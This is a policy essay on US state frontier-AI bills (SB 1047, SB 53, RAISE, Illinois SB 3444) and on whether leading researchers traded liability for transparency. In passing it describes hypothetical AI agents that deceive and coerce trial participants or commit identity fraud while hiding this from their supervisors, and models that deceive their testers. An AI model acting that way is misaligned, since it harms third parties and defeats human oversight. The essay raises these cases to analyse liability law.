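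New York legislators could have kept the stronger law by not passing the chapter amendment, in which case the June text would have taken effect. They passed the amendment, and breaking the deal would presumably have made it very hard to get this governor's signature on anything controversial again. So the stronger law was unavailable only to legislators who meant to keep their word, which is a real constraint but a weaker one than a veto.

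### What the companies wanted

Anthropic moved furthest. It had spoken positively about parts of SB 1047 without formally supporting it, but it endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, a few days after the last major cuts to the bill. Anthropic (2025) said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047 and would have preferred a federal law, but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The San Francisco Public Press found that Anthropic had also spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, though there is no evidence of which changes, if any, resulted.

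On 11 August, OpenAI's head of global affairs sought a way round California's rules in a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). The letter, which PYMNTS quoted, proposed that the state presume a developer was complying if it had signed either the European Union's code of practice for AI or an agreement with the federal government's AI testing centre. OpenAI (2025) presented this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state laws, and asked readers to imagine the Space Race if state regulations had impeded the development of transistors.

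Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called OpenAI's argument "very disingenuous" because the company had never set out principles for the federal regulation it said it preferred. He suspected that it simply wanted fewer bills.

Meta's response was milder: a spokesperson told Zeff that the company favoured regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation, and that SB 53 was "a step in that direction". Meta also put $65 million into two political funds, mostly to support industry-friendly candidates in California.

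Wiener told Zeff that some large AI companies did not support SB 53 but were "not at war with it in the way they were with SB 1047". He then said that SB 1047 was "more of a liability bill" and SB 53 "more of a transparency bill". In context, he was explaining why companies had stopped fighting so hard, not saying that liability had been a bad idea.

Companies' willingness to accept regulation changed after 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California for more regulation after cybersecurity incidents involving its own models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In September, it endorsed four state bills, including SB 813, which by then required independent risk assessments (Nair, 2026). This suggests that people who settled for less in 2025 could reasonably expect another chance to pass a stronger law, though it doesn't show that one could have passed that year.

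### From lawmakers to researchers

The case for a tactical retreat is strong for Wiener and Gounardes. It is weaker for Bengio, Hinton and Russell, who did not need a governor's signature. They could have endorsed SB 53 and said in an article or interview that they still wanted a duty of care.

Bores's best-known line, "The optimal version is one that exists," is also weak evidence of a tactical retreat, though it sounds like a defense of settling for a weak law. He was comparing a state law with a federal one, and meant that New York should not wait for Congress. He said it to Transformer in October 2025, two months before Hochul's rewrite, when he was still defending a bill that banned the release of unreasonably risky models.

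The December 2025 post *consider calling the ny governor about the raise act* looks more like an openly tactical endorsement. It called the bill "excessively basic", listed the audits and other provisions it had lost since the first draft, and exclaimed "Look at what they took from us!", but still urged New Yorkers to phone Governor Hochul and lobby for it. The three professors' 2025 endorsements contain nothing like this.

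The best evidence that Hinton and Bengio made a tactical retreat is their support for the RAISE Act. If they had decided that states should only gather information for now, they would have had good reason to object to its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Instead they backed the stronger bill in New York, where the legislature was offering one, and the weaker bill in California a month later, as people would if they wanted as much as they could get. This shows that they still wanted binding rules, though not necessarily liability, since the RAISE Act did not let the state claim damages.

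Their support for SB 813 suggests the opposite, since that bill would have protected some developers from lawsuits, and SB 53 did not yet have a transparency version to compare it with. In *Open Letter*, Hinton, Bengio and colleagues called SB 813 "pragmatic", which could mean they were settling for what they could get. But they also praised its design more highly than people usually praise a fallback.

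Decoded's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* took the letter as a sign that less ambitious bills were winning over people who had opposed SB 1047. If the professors were being tactical, they were willing to give up some liability provisions to build a coalition with former opponents, which isn't quite the same as retreating because of a veto.

Russell's position is the hardest to determine. He was not among the named supporters of the RAISE Act, and his one statement on SB 53, which praised the legislature for approaching the issue in a "thoughtful manner", doesn't show whether he was pleased or disappointed with the final bill.

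A tactical retreat can also involve a change of mind, and Wiener seems to have both compromised and changed his. He dropped liability because it "didn't fly" politically, but the experts' arguments helped determine what he added. He told Frazier and colleagues that the working group had made "some really solid recommendations". Newsom had already signed the bill by then, so Wiener had less reason to flatter him.

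The researchers could also have been persuaded by the working group, but its case for disclosure gave them no reason to give up on a duty of care. Bengio could have found that case convincing and still wanted both, especially as SB 1047 had included both. Only an argument that the duty of care was mistaken or premature would have given him a reason to prefer the weaker bill.

The retreat was tactical for any of them who would have chosen SB 1047 over the narrower bill in July 2025 if Newsom had been willing to sign either. Their statements that year don't show which bill they preferred. Bengio's 2024 complaint about companies grading their own homework and Hinton's wish for "real teeth" suggest that both would have picked SB 1047. There is little evidence about Russell except the letter he signed in 2024, which called SB 1047 the "bare minimum".

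## The case that dropping liability gave up too much

The researchers could have had sound tactical reasons for backing SB 53 and still have given up the most useful part of SB 1047. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has made the fullest case for relying on liability, although he writes mostly about AI law in general, not these two bills. Newsom's working group wanted disclosure first because nobody knows how dangerous AI will become. Weil thinks the same uncertainty is a reason to make developers pay for the harm they cause.

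### Making developers pay for the risk

A developer that releases a powerful model keeps the revenue, but if the model helps someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims will be people who never dealt with the company. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that such externalities are the core problem of AI policy. A company that pays for only part of the harm it risks causing will take too little care, so the law should make it pay for the rest.

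Economists usually recommend a tax to address climate change, because it is easy to count tonnes of carbon dioxide and very hard to trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks the opposite is true of AI, because nobody can reliably measure how much danger a model creates when it is released, but if it hurts someone, investigators will often be able to tell which model did it. He therefore thinks it makes more sense to charge developers after the harm than before it.

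Liability also requires less knowledge from the government. A regulator who writes safety rules has to know which precautions work, and AI developers usually know more about that than the regulator does. Developers who expect to pay for accidents have a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions themselves.

People who disagree about the danger of AI can accept the same liability rule, because a company that thinks catastrophes are science fiction should expect to pay almost nothing under it. The four professors made a similar argument for SB 1047, but it works better for liability alone, which imposes no upfront costs.

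Weil wants strict liability rather than the reasonable-care standard. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers, to which courts already apply strict liability. He objects to negligence mainly because courts ask narrow questions. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been safer for everyone else.

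In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety methods, but not whether it should have built that kind of model at all. Those methods may not be good enough, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A company that only has to use them also has little reason to invent better ones.

SB 1047 relied on reasonable care too, so much of this is an argument for a stronger law than the one Newsom vetoed.

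Liability could discourage innovation. If an AI system helps discover a drug, patients get much of the benefit, and a developer that pays for all the harm but collects only some of the benefit may hold back worthwhile products. Weil responds that governments should subsidise useful work directly instead of letting companies impose risks on strangers. That is reasonable in principle, but a state could easily adopt liability without ever providing the subsidies.

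### A $10 billion company and a $100 billion risk

Suppose a company worth $10 billion is about to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm. Another three months of testing would cost the company $200 million and halve the risk. The expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, so the delay is well worth it for society. The law determines whether it is also worth it for the company.

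| Rule | Company's expected loss if it releases now | Expected loss after the delay | What it saves by spending $200m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability and no disclosure | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Disclosure alone | Lost business, if any | Less lost business, if any | Uncertain |
| Strict liability | $100m | $50m | $50m |
| Strict liability with punitive damages for near misses | $1bn | $500m | $500m |
| Strict liability with full compulsory insurance | At least $1bn | At least $500m | About $500m |

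Strict liability alone isn't enough, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion plans to release a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The company's expected loss is $100 million, and the other $900 million in expected harm falls on the victims. If a safety measure would cost $200 million and reduce the company's expected loss by only $50 million, the company would lose money by adopting it, so it releases the model without it.

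Disclosure alone gives the company even less direct reason to wait. Under a law like SB 53, it has to describe its testing and summarise its risk assessment. It could be fined for skipping the extra three months only if it had promised them in its safety plan, and the fine would be at most $1 million, or half a percent of what it saved.

Publication could still matter if customers left, staff resigned, or legislators passed a stricter law in response. A company that openly admitted to a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster would probably face all three. But the company writes the summary itself and is unlikely to state the danger so plainly. Its investors also have little reason to press for more caution, since without liability they would lose almost nothing if strangers got hurt.

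SB 53 leaves things somewhat better than disclosure alone would, because victims can still sue for negligence. But they would have to prove carelessness, so the company's expected loss would be below $100 million. SB 1047 would also have let the state claim damages, though the company still couldn't have paid more than $10 billion. In this example, SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models might have done more good than its damages provision, because a court order to stop works just as well against a company that can't pay.

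#### Near misses and insurance

Weil's first solution is to make companies pay damages for catastrophes that nearly happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. If the jury decides that deploying such a system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm was $2 billion. Weil would divide that among the participants, giving each another $20 million in punitive damages.

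Strictly, that sum is too low unless a near miss was almost certain. Suppose the $10 billion company's model has a 20 percent chance of causing a small accident that reveals the danger. The company would expect to pay the award only one time in five, so the award would have to be $4.5 billion to add the missing $900 million to its expected liability. The company could survive that, but if such an accident were half as likely, the award would have to be $9 billion, which would nearly bankrupt it.

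Courts are a long way from awarding such sums. They normally grant punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award many times the victim's actual loss. In the clinical trial, the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

He accepts that juries would struggle to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. But he replies that anyone who regulates AI has to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes it after seeing how the system failed. This is a good reply to people who prefer detailed safety rules, but it is less persuasive against people who want disclosure first to improve the estimate before anyone spends billions based on it.

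Weil's other solution is compulsory insurance, with required coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A company that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up enough money, couldn't deploy the model. Because the insurer has its own money at stake, it may be more cautious than an overconfident developer. But insurance only works if someone can pay the claim, and Weil calls the largest risks uninsurable, which is why he also needs punitive damages.

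### Proof and timing

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness, but they still have to prove that the model caused their injury. That may be easy if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and left records of what it did, but it is much harder if a terrorist got help from two chatbots, a textbook and a friend with a chemistry degree.

Some harms are too indirect for any court to hold a developer liable for them. In Weil's example, a company openly releases a model, Chinese developers learn enough from it to catch up, and OpenAI feels pressure to hurry and releases something dangerous. It isn't plausible to make the first company pay for the resulting harm. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) lists other cases that are hard to address through liability: election interference, foreign developers who have no assets to seize, and governments that use AI themselves.

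Another objection is that damages come too late. After a catastrophe the company would be bankrupt, and in the worst case there might be no working courts. Weil answers that companies respond to what they expect to pay, so the threat of damages changes their behavior before anyone is hurt. For the largest harms, however, this depends on courts awarding punitive damages after near misses. If a model behaves well until it can do enormous damage, there will be no smaller case in which to award them. Weil doesn't see strong reasons to expect this, but he admits that his scheme would fail if it happened.

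Disclosure has an advantage over liability when a model deceives its testers in a laboratory. The deception is a warning sign, but nobody can sue over it because it hasn't injured anyone. SB 53 requires the developer to report at least some of these cases to the state.

Liability can also discourage companies from looking for danger. A developer that investigates whether its model could help make a weapon may create a document showing that it knew the risk, and a plaintiff's lawyer would be delighted to find it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls tort liability "actively perverse" in certain respects, and points out that society relies heavily on the developers themselves to discover these risks. (Tort law is the body of law that covers negligence and strict liability.)

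Ramakrishnan had earlier written *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, and Weil's *Centerpiece* article was a reply to it. The three saw liability as useful mainly for filling gaps until proper regulation was in place. But Ramakrishnan's objection is not an argument for SB 53, because he wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce risks before anything goes wrong. That is closer to the audits and the bar on release that California also dropped.

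### Misuse and open models

Industry groups argued instead that liability for misuse punishes the wrong party. In the letter asking Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, Hedger wrote that nobody blames a carmaker when a driver speeds, or a software company when a criminal types a fraudulent letter in a word processor. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, wrote to State Assembly leaders comparing developers to an engine maker whose product explodes after a mechanic modified it (CCIA 2025).

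These comparisons are fair for harms that a developer couldn't have foreseen or prevented. They are less convincing for a model that gives expert help with a weapon to a novice, which a word processor can't do. A carmaker is responsible for brakes that fail but not for drivers who speed, and much of the argument is about whether a weak safeguard is more like the failed brakes or the speeding.

Open models are a harder case for liability because once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't watch how people use the model, block a malicious user or take the model back. The AI Alliance (2025) said RAISE would make open-source developers liable for "scenarios they cannot prevent" and would probably act as a ban on releasing large open models in New York. A year earlier, it had similarly argued in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that liability for all kinds of later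 uses would make open release "unviable".

The Alliance was probably right that liability would make some companies keep their models closed. On Weil's reasoning, that is sometimes the correct result. A developer can decide whether to release a model but can't prevent misuse afterward, and because release is permanent, it has reason to take more care over the decision. But universities and small companies would lose access to some models that would never have hurt anyone. Neither side has measured how large that loss would be.

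CCIA also attacked RAISE's ban on shifting liability onto users by contract, which legislators removed before passing the bill. Open-source licences have included such terms for decades, and CCIA said that developers "cannot function" without them. Weil partly agrees with the industry. He would give companies and their customers wide freedom to decide between themselves who pays, except when the harm falls on outsiders, who never had a chance to negotiate.

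### How disclosure helps people who sue

Weil doesn't think states have to choose between disclosure and liability. In April 2025, he and Mackenzie Arnold sent comments to Newsom's working group on its draft report, which barely discussed liability. In these comments (*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, 2025), they supported the group's transparency proposals but thought they would achieve little alone. The group had used oil companies' hidden research to show the value of disclosure. Weil and Arnold replied that climate science had been reasonably clear for decades, and that knowing the facts had not given oil companies a reason to stop.

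In their comments, they also explain how transparency supports liability. The hardest part of a negligence case against an AI developer may be showing what a careful developer would have done, and published safety plans are useful evidence of that.

Suppose a company states in its plan that outside biologists will test every model before release. Its managers get impatient and release one before the biologists finish. The model helps a user make a toxin, and forty people fall ill. The victims' lawyers can show the jury the plan as evidence that the company thought the test was necessary, and then show that it didn't wait for the test to finish. They would still have to prove that finishing the test would have prevented the poisoning.

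If the company had never promised the test but three of its rivals had, a victim's lawyers could use the rivals' plans to show that the precaution was well known and affordable. Before developers had to publish their plans, a victim might have needed years of litigation to get this evidence.

The company can also use its plan to argue to the jury that it followed good practice and kept every promise. Weil and Arnold accept that this is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive, because a jury can decide that the whole industry was careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) makes a similar point about voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. American courts ask what practice is reasonable, not just what is common, so a good standard may count against a company that ignored it, even if no law required it.

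A plaintiff's lawyer could also quote the finding on due care that appears in both SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. In the New York State Senate's text, the finding calls for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

SB 53 already gives companies a reason to promise little, and the risk of lawsuits strengthens it, since a broken promise could cost far more in damages than in fines. But a vague plan is poor evidence that a company took care, so companies also have a reason to be specific. On balance, SB 53 probably makes negligence claims somewhat easier to win, even though Wiener advertised the bill with the words "No liability".

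### Illinois SB 3444

Disclosure can help victims in this way only if they can still sue. Weil and Arnold warned the working group against protecting companies from lawsuits in return for light requirements such as transparency. They said this would be historically unusual and would give companies much less reason to do anything the law didn't explicitly require.

A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 proposed almost exactly that trade. Under SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" as long as it

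- had not caused them intentionally or recklessly
- had published a safety plan and followed it before releasing the model
- had published a report on the model's risks when it released it.

Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI system acting almost alone and doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. The plan needed to include only a "high-level summary" of the company's tests, safeguards and security, and the company could remove trade secrets from it.

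A company that already had a similar plan could also have qualified by accepting the European Union's safety rules or signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had asked Newsom for much the same arrangement in August 2025, though as a way to comply with the state's rules, not as protection from lawsuits.

Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and going ahead anyway, which is much worse than carelessness. A company that failed to run an obvious test would normally be negligent but not reckless, so SB 3444 would have protected it. The protection applied only to the largest disasters, so victims could have sued a careless developer whose model killed 20 people, but perhaps not one whose model killed 200. Weil's argument calls for the reverse, because companies already pay too small a share of the largest harms.

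SB 3444 did not require developers to publish anything. A developer that kept its safety plan secret would have lost the bill's legal protection but broken no rule. The bill also let each company write its own standards, while SB 813 at least tied its protection to standards written by outside experts.

OpenAI supported SB 3444. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes WIRED's report that several policy experts considered the bill more extreme than anything the company had backed before. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said that 90 percent of people in an Illinois poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. His group opposed the bill and commissioned or ran the poll, and few people would say yes to a question put that way, so the figure probably overstates opposition to SB 3444 itself.

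Legal scholars strongly criticized the bill. Weil told Fortune that it was "pretty indefensible" because it would give companies near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, reports that Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, said intent and recklessness are not the usual test for highly dangerous activities and would be very hard to prove for AI.

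Anthropic opposed the bill too. Cesar Fernandez, who handles its state government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The company instead backed SB 3261, a transparency bill that would also have made developers liable for some serious harms to children. So by 2026 at least one large developer had said publicly that disclosure should not replace liability, although it is much easier for a company to oppose a liability shield than to ask for a new legal duty.

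OpenAI changed its position in May, when its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability protection and had been "silent" about it while backing the rest of the bill, as Miller reported from Transformer. Her account is hard to accept at face value, because the protection was the bill's main legal effect and publishing a plan was only a condition for getting it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315, the successor to SB 3261.

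SB 3444, which would have given AI developers immunity in exchange for disclosure, never got out of committee. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315, on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). SB 315 restored the audits that California and New York had dropped, but according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, it gave injured people no new right to sue.

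### Liability bills in Rhode Island and New York

Weil also helped design a Rhode Island liability bill that Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Lauren Carson sponsored in 2025. It dealt with accidents in which the user of an AI system has done nothing wrong. Weil's example is a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send fraudulent emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this from the user. The victims can't blame the user, and to win against the developer they have to identify a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible.

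Under the Rhode Island bill, the developer would have had to pay if the AI agent's conduct would have been wrongful for a human and nobody else was at fault. The developer could avoid liability by showing that the agent had met the standard that applies to humans doing the same job. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), Gu called clear liability standards "an important first step", almost the same words that researchers used about SB 1047 and SB 53.

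This standard is milder than liability for dynamite. A court would ask whether the AI had behaved as a careful person would, regardless of how careful the developer had been. The developer would be liable if its AI stole identities, but not if the AI missed a tumour that most good doctors would also miss.

The bill also avoids the industry's complaint about misuse, since a developer isn't strictly liable when the user meant to cause harm. But that exception applies when a terrorist asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, one of the main dangers behind SB 1047, so his victims would still have to prove negligence. The bill doesn't provide for insurance or near-miss damages either, so the company worth $10 billion would still have little reason to spend $200 million on testing.

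In February 2026, Carson and three other representatives introduced a new version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). It extended the liability to all injuries, including those to the system's users. But it also turned the comparison with humans into an "absolute defense" against every kind of claim, including ordinary negligence. A company that had skipped all testing could apparently have escaped a lawsuit if its system performed as well as a competent person. In that respect the bill would have weakened existing law. A committee held it for further study on 26 March, according to BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026).

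Munis reported that Weil also worked with lawmakers in New York. On 9 June 2025, Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which closely follows the Rhode Island approach but applies only to models above the cost and computing thresholds used in SB 1047. It would make developers strictly liable for harm to people who weren't using the model. Its defences apply only to strict liability, so victims could still sue for negligence.

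Three days later, the legislature passed Bores's RAISE Act. He was sponsoring both bills at once, so he evidently didn't regard disclosure as a replacement for liability. His view doesn't show what Hinton or Bengio thought when they backed RAISE. RAISE became law in a weaker form, but the liability bill had no other sponsor and in January 2026 was back before the committee where it started, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025).

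## What an endorsement shows, and what the researchers asked for next

People can sign the same letter for opposite reasons. Suppose Anna, an imaginary AI researcher, values a strong law at 10, a narrow law at 4 and no law at 0. The strong bill has a 10 percent chance of passing and the narrow bill has a 75 percent chance. The numbers are invented, though 75 percent happens to be Dean Ball's estimate for SB 53. If Anna has time to campaign for only one bill, the strong one is worth 10 × 0.10 = 1 to her and the narrow one is worth 4 × 0.75 = 3. So she backs the narrow bill, even though she would much rather have the strong law.

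Anna should compare how much her support would raise each bill's chance of passing, rather than the bills' total chances, as above. She should still back the narrow bill if her support would raise its chance more than two and a half times as much as the strong bill's, which is plausible if the governor has just vetoed the strong one.

Ben, another imaginary researcher, has decided that courts would be bad at judging how careful an AI developer should be. He values the narrow law at 8 and the strong law at 4. Given each bill's chance of passing, backing the narrow one is worth 6 to him and backing the strong one is worth 0.4, so he signs the same letter as Anna. They would disagree only if the strong bill's chance of passing rose above 30 percent. Anna would then switch to it, but Ben wouldn't, because even if it were certain to pass, backing it would be worth only 4 to him.

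Clara has the same values as Anna but doesn't compare the two bills. She backs any bill that is better than no law, so she endorses SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. She has neither changed her mind nor made a tactical retreat.

Clara's approach is a third explanation of what the researchers did. None of the articles, letters and reports discussed above argues for it, so it is only an inference from the pattern of endorsements. But it fits the situation in California quite well, because nobody had to choose between SB 1047 and SB 53, and signing one letter didn't stop anyone from signing another.

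An endorsement does rule out the view that a narrow law is worse than nothing because it would get in the way of a stronger one. Suppose a strong law is worth 10 to Anna and a narrow one is worth 4. If no law passes this year, there is a 50 percent chance of a strong law later, so she can expect 5. If passing the narrow law cuts that chance to 10 percent, she can expect 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so she shouldn't sign. If it cuts the chance only to 30 percent, she can expect 5.8, so she should. Researchers who backed SB 53 therefore probably didn't expect it to make stronger laws much less likely, assuming they had thought about it.

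Better evidence comes from what the researchers asked for when no bill limited their options. Ben would stop asking for liability, or at least wait until disclosure had produced some evidence. Anna and Clara would both keep asking, so they are harder to tell apart, but Anna, unlike Clara, has a reason to keep quiet about liability while a governor is deciding whether to sign a bill.

A demand made in October 2026 is much weaker evidence of what someone believed in the summer of 2025 than one made in autumn 2025. Several alarming incidents involving AI models took place in 2026, and they could have changed anyone's mind.

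### Bengio

In a talk at a Montreal technology conference, Bengio said governments could do two major things to make companies develop AI more carefully: require transparency and hold them liable. He called these two of the main strengths of SB 1047. *AI development is like speeding in a car* (Lowey, 2024) reported the talk 17 days after the veto, though Bengio may have given it earlier.

Bengio used "transparency" to mean published safety plans and legal protection for whistleblowers. Liability would make companies' scientists and lawyers ask whether they were acting reasonably given the known risks, since they might have to defend their choices in court. The government wouldn't tell companies exactly how to develop AI. Bengio thought this approach "actually stimulates innovation". His argument is close to Weil's, and it fills a gap in the 2024 letter, which said almost nothing about lawsuits.

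Bengio asked for much the same combination on 6 November 2025, less than six weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. He told a London audience that governments must require more transparency about how developers manage risk and also give companies incentives to take the risks seriously (Hersey, 2025, *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*). He suggested the European Union's AI Act as a possible model.

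Bengio probably meant insurance as the incentive. The Financial Times reported that day that he wanted governments to force AI companies to buy "nuclear-style insurance". He linked to the article but put it more mildly, writing that liability insurance for AI developers "could be an excellent market-based incentive" and was "an option worth considering". American nuclear operators have to carry insurance, but federal law caps what they pay after an accident, so the nuclear comparison leaves open how much an AI developer would owe.

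SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026, so Bengio raised the idea of liability insurance before any company had filed a report under it. He had therefore probably not come to agree with Ben that states should collect evidence first and consider liability afterwards, because there was no new evidence to act on yet.

It is harder to say whether Bengio was more like Anna or Clara. His July 2025 statement on SB 53 didn't mention liability, just as Anna's wouldn't have. But he made a larger demand while the bill was still on Governor Newsom's desk. On 22 September 2025, he announced that he and more than 200 other prominent figures had signed a call for international "red lines", limits that no AI developer may cross. The call, which Marcus quoted, asked governments to reach an agreement "with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Still, an international agreement was unlikely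 to worry Newsom as much as a demand for lawsuits against Californian companies.

Bengio's record before SB 1047 supports the comparison with Clara. DigiconAsia's *Canadian AI pioneer’s 2023 warning on AI regulation brought to bear* (2026) reports that in 2023 he recommended an American agency for advanced AI modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. A year later he endorsed SB 1047, which did not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. He had already backed a bill that fell short of what he wanted before Newsom's veto, so the veto isn't needed to explain why he did it again.

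Bengio kept asking for more regulation after SB 53 became law. In October 2025 he promoted a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. On the same day, he and Charlotte Stix argued in TIME that companies' internal use of their own models needed transparency and effective public oversight. SB 53 already required developers to send California summaries of some risks from this use, so their main new request was oversight.

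In 2026 Bengio's public demands were mostly for international action. Early in the year he told Transformer that slow progress on managing AI risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", and compared a future AI agreement to the rules countries had accepted for nuclear risks. In April, after Anthropic announced a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, he called for urgent international cooperation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*).

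He gave his reasons that month in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He said companies and countries are racing each other, so it can make sense for each to cut corners on safety even though this is dangerous for everyone. He also worried that a small group could use a perfectly obedient AI to build a dictatorship, and thought this was now probably more likely than losing control of AI by accident. He wanted a coalition of countries, starting with democracies, to develop advanced AI safely and share the benefits.

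A state liability law wouldn't do much about either problem. It can't bind a foreign government, and a dictator who controls the courts has no reason to fear a lawsuit. Bengio may have come to see liability as less important for these reasons, rather than because he had decided that disclosure was enough.

His most urgent request was that companies not design the next generation of AI with systems they can't trust. None of the five California and New York texts would have banned that practice outright.

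### Russell

Russell argued at length for liability in January 2026, about four months after he endorsed SB 53 and in the month it took effect. He was answering questions from members of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a non-profit he leads. The fullest account of the session is Stellar Moments' written summary, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026).

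He complained that software companies use their licence agreements to avoid paying for harm, and cited a Microsoft licence that limits the company's liability to $5. He contrasted this with medicines, which he said would be subject to strict liability. That is too simple, since American courts often excuse the maker of a properly manufactured drug that came with adequate warnings. But the comparison makes clear that he wanted AI developers to be more exposed to lawsuits than they were.

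Russell expected liability to work mainly through insurance. A company that might have to pay for a disaster seeks insurance, and the insurer requires it to take safety precautions before selling it a policy. He pointed out that electricity caused frequent fires and electrocutions when it first came into homes. Insurers responded by jointly setting up Underwriters Laboratories, which still certifies products. He also cited economists at Berkeley who regarded liability as "probably the most powerful lever".

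Russell's other main example was Boeing, which the four professors had also used in their 2024 letter. Two crashes of the 737 Max killed 346 people and cost about $80 billion. Russell used the case to argue that weak regulation can damage an industry. But it is weak evidence that liability deters companies from taking risks, because Boeing knew it would have to pay for crashes and still took the risk. The case better supports having someone outside the company check the aircraft before it flies.

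Russell proposed a list of things AI systems must never do, such as copying themselves or giving advice on biological weapons. He wanted developers to prove before release that their systems would comply, because he did not think fines after the harm would be enough. Greater dangers would require stronger proof. An AI system that impersonated a human once a month might be tolerable, but he suggested limiting the risk of human extinction to perhaps one chance in 100 million per year.

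AI companies object that they don't know how to meet any numerical limit on risk. Russell replied that nobody would accept this from a nuclear power station. He is right that it's a bad excuse, but his rule is far stricter than SB 1047 was. If developers can't estimate the risk from today's models at all, they can't show that it is below one in 100 million, and a regulator who applied the rule strictly would have to keep those models off the market.

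By July 2026 Russell was asking governments to intervene in the AI race itself. In *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels reports that Russell said on a podcast that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were willing to stop if all their competitors did. He took this to mean that governments should help the companies reach an agreement or impose control themselves. One chief executive had told him that governments wouldn't act until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl.

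The January session makes it unlikely that Russell had turned against liability when he endorsed SB 53. He had little time to change his mind twice, and companies had barely started complying with the law. But his silence about liability in September 2025 is consistent with either Anna's or Clara's thinking.

### Hinton

Hinton later also called for stronger regulation, but his demands had little to do with lawsuits. In a CNN interview that The Daily Beast reported, he said the "very least" the government could do was insist that big companies test their chatbots properly, for example to make sure they didn't encourage children to kill themselves. SB 53 deals only with catastrophic risks, so it doesn't meet even this minimum. He also told CBS News that AI companies should spend about a third of their computing power on safety research, though he was advising companies, not proposing a law.

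In April 2026, Hinton called for strict regulation in a video address to a conference in Geneva, according to Digital Journal (2026). He warned that opponents were spending huge sums to persuade the public that regulating AI meant slowing progress. *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence* (Wood, 2026) reported that by September he was willing to ask for a slowdown himself. He considered the risk of losing control significant, but said experts were only guessing at the odds.

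Hinton made his most specific proposal in an interview on 6 October 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of it, he wanted AI developers to prove that frontier models were safe before releasing them, with independent experts checking the evidence, much as drug companies must. The idea had come up at a private briefing for US senators that he had just attended. The briefing left him slightly more hopeful about Congress, although he noted that the senators who came were already worried about AI. He did not expect AI development to stop, and he thought governments might have only a year or two left to prepare.

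Hinton was now asking for much the same government permission that the 2024 letter had said SB 1047 did not require. He may have wanted it all along, since the letter described the bill, not the professors' ideal law. If he did change his mind, he moved towards stricter regulation.

That doesn't settle what he thought when he endorsed SB 53, because most of these demands date from 2026, after he had seen much more capable models and several serious incidents. They also don't show that he still wanted liability, since someone who wants independent experts to stop a dangerous model before its release may not care much whether victims can sue afterwards. His support for the RAISE Act is still the best evidence that he wanted binding rules in 2025.

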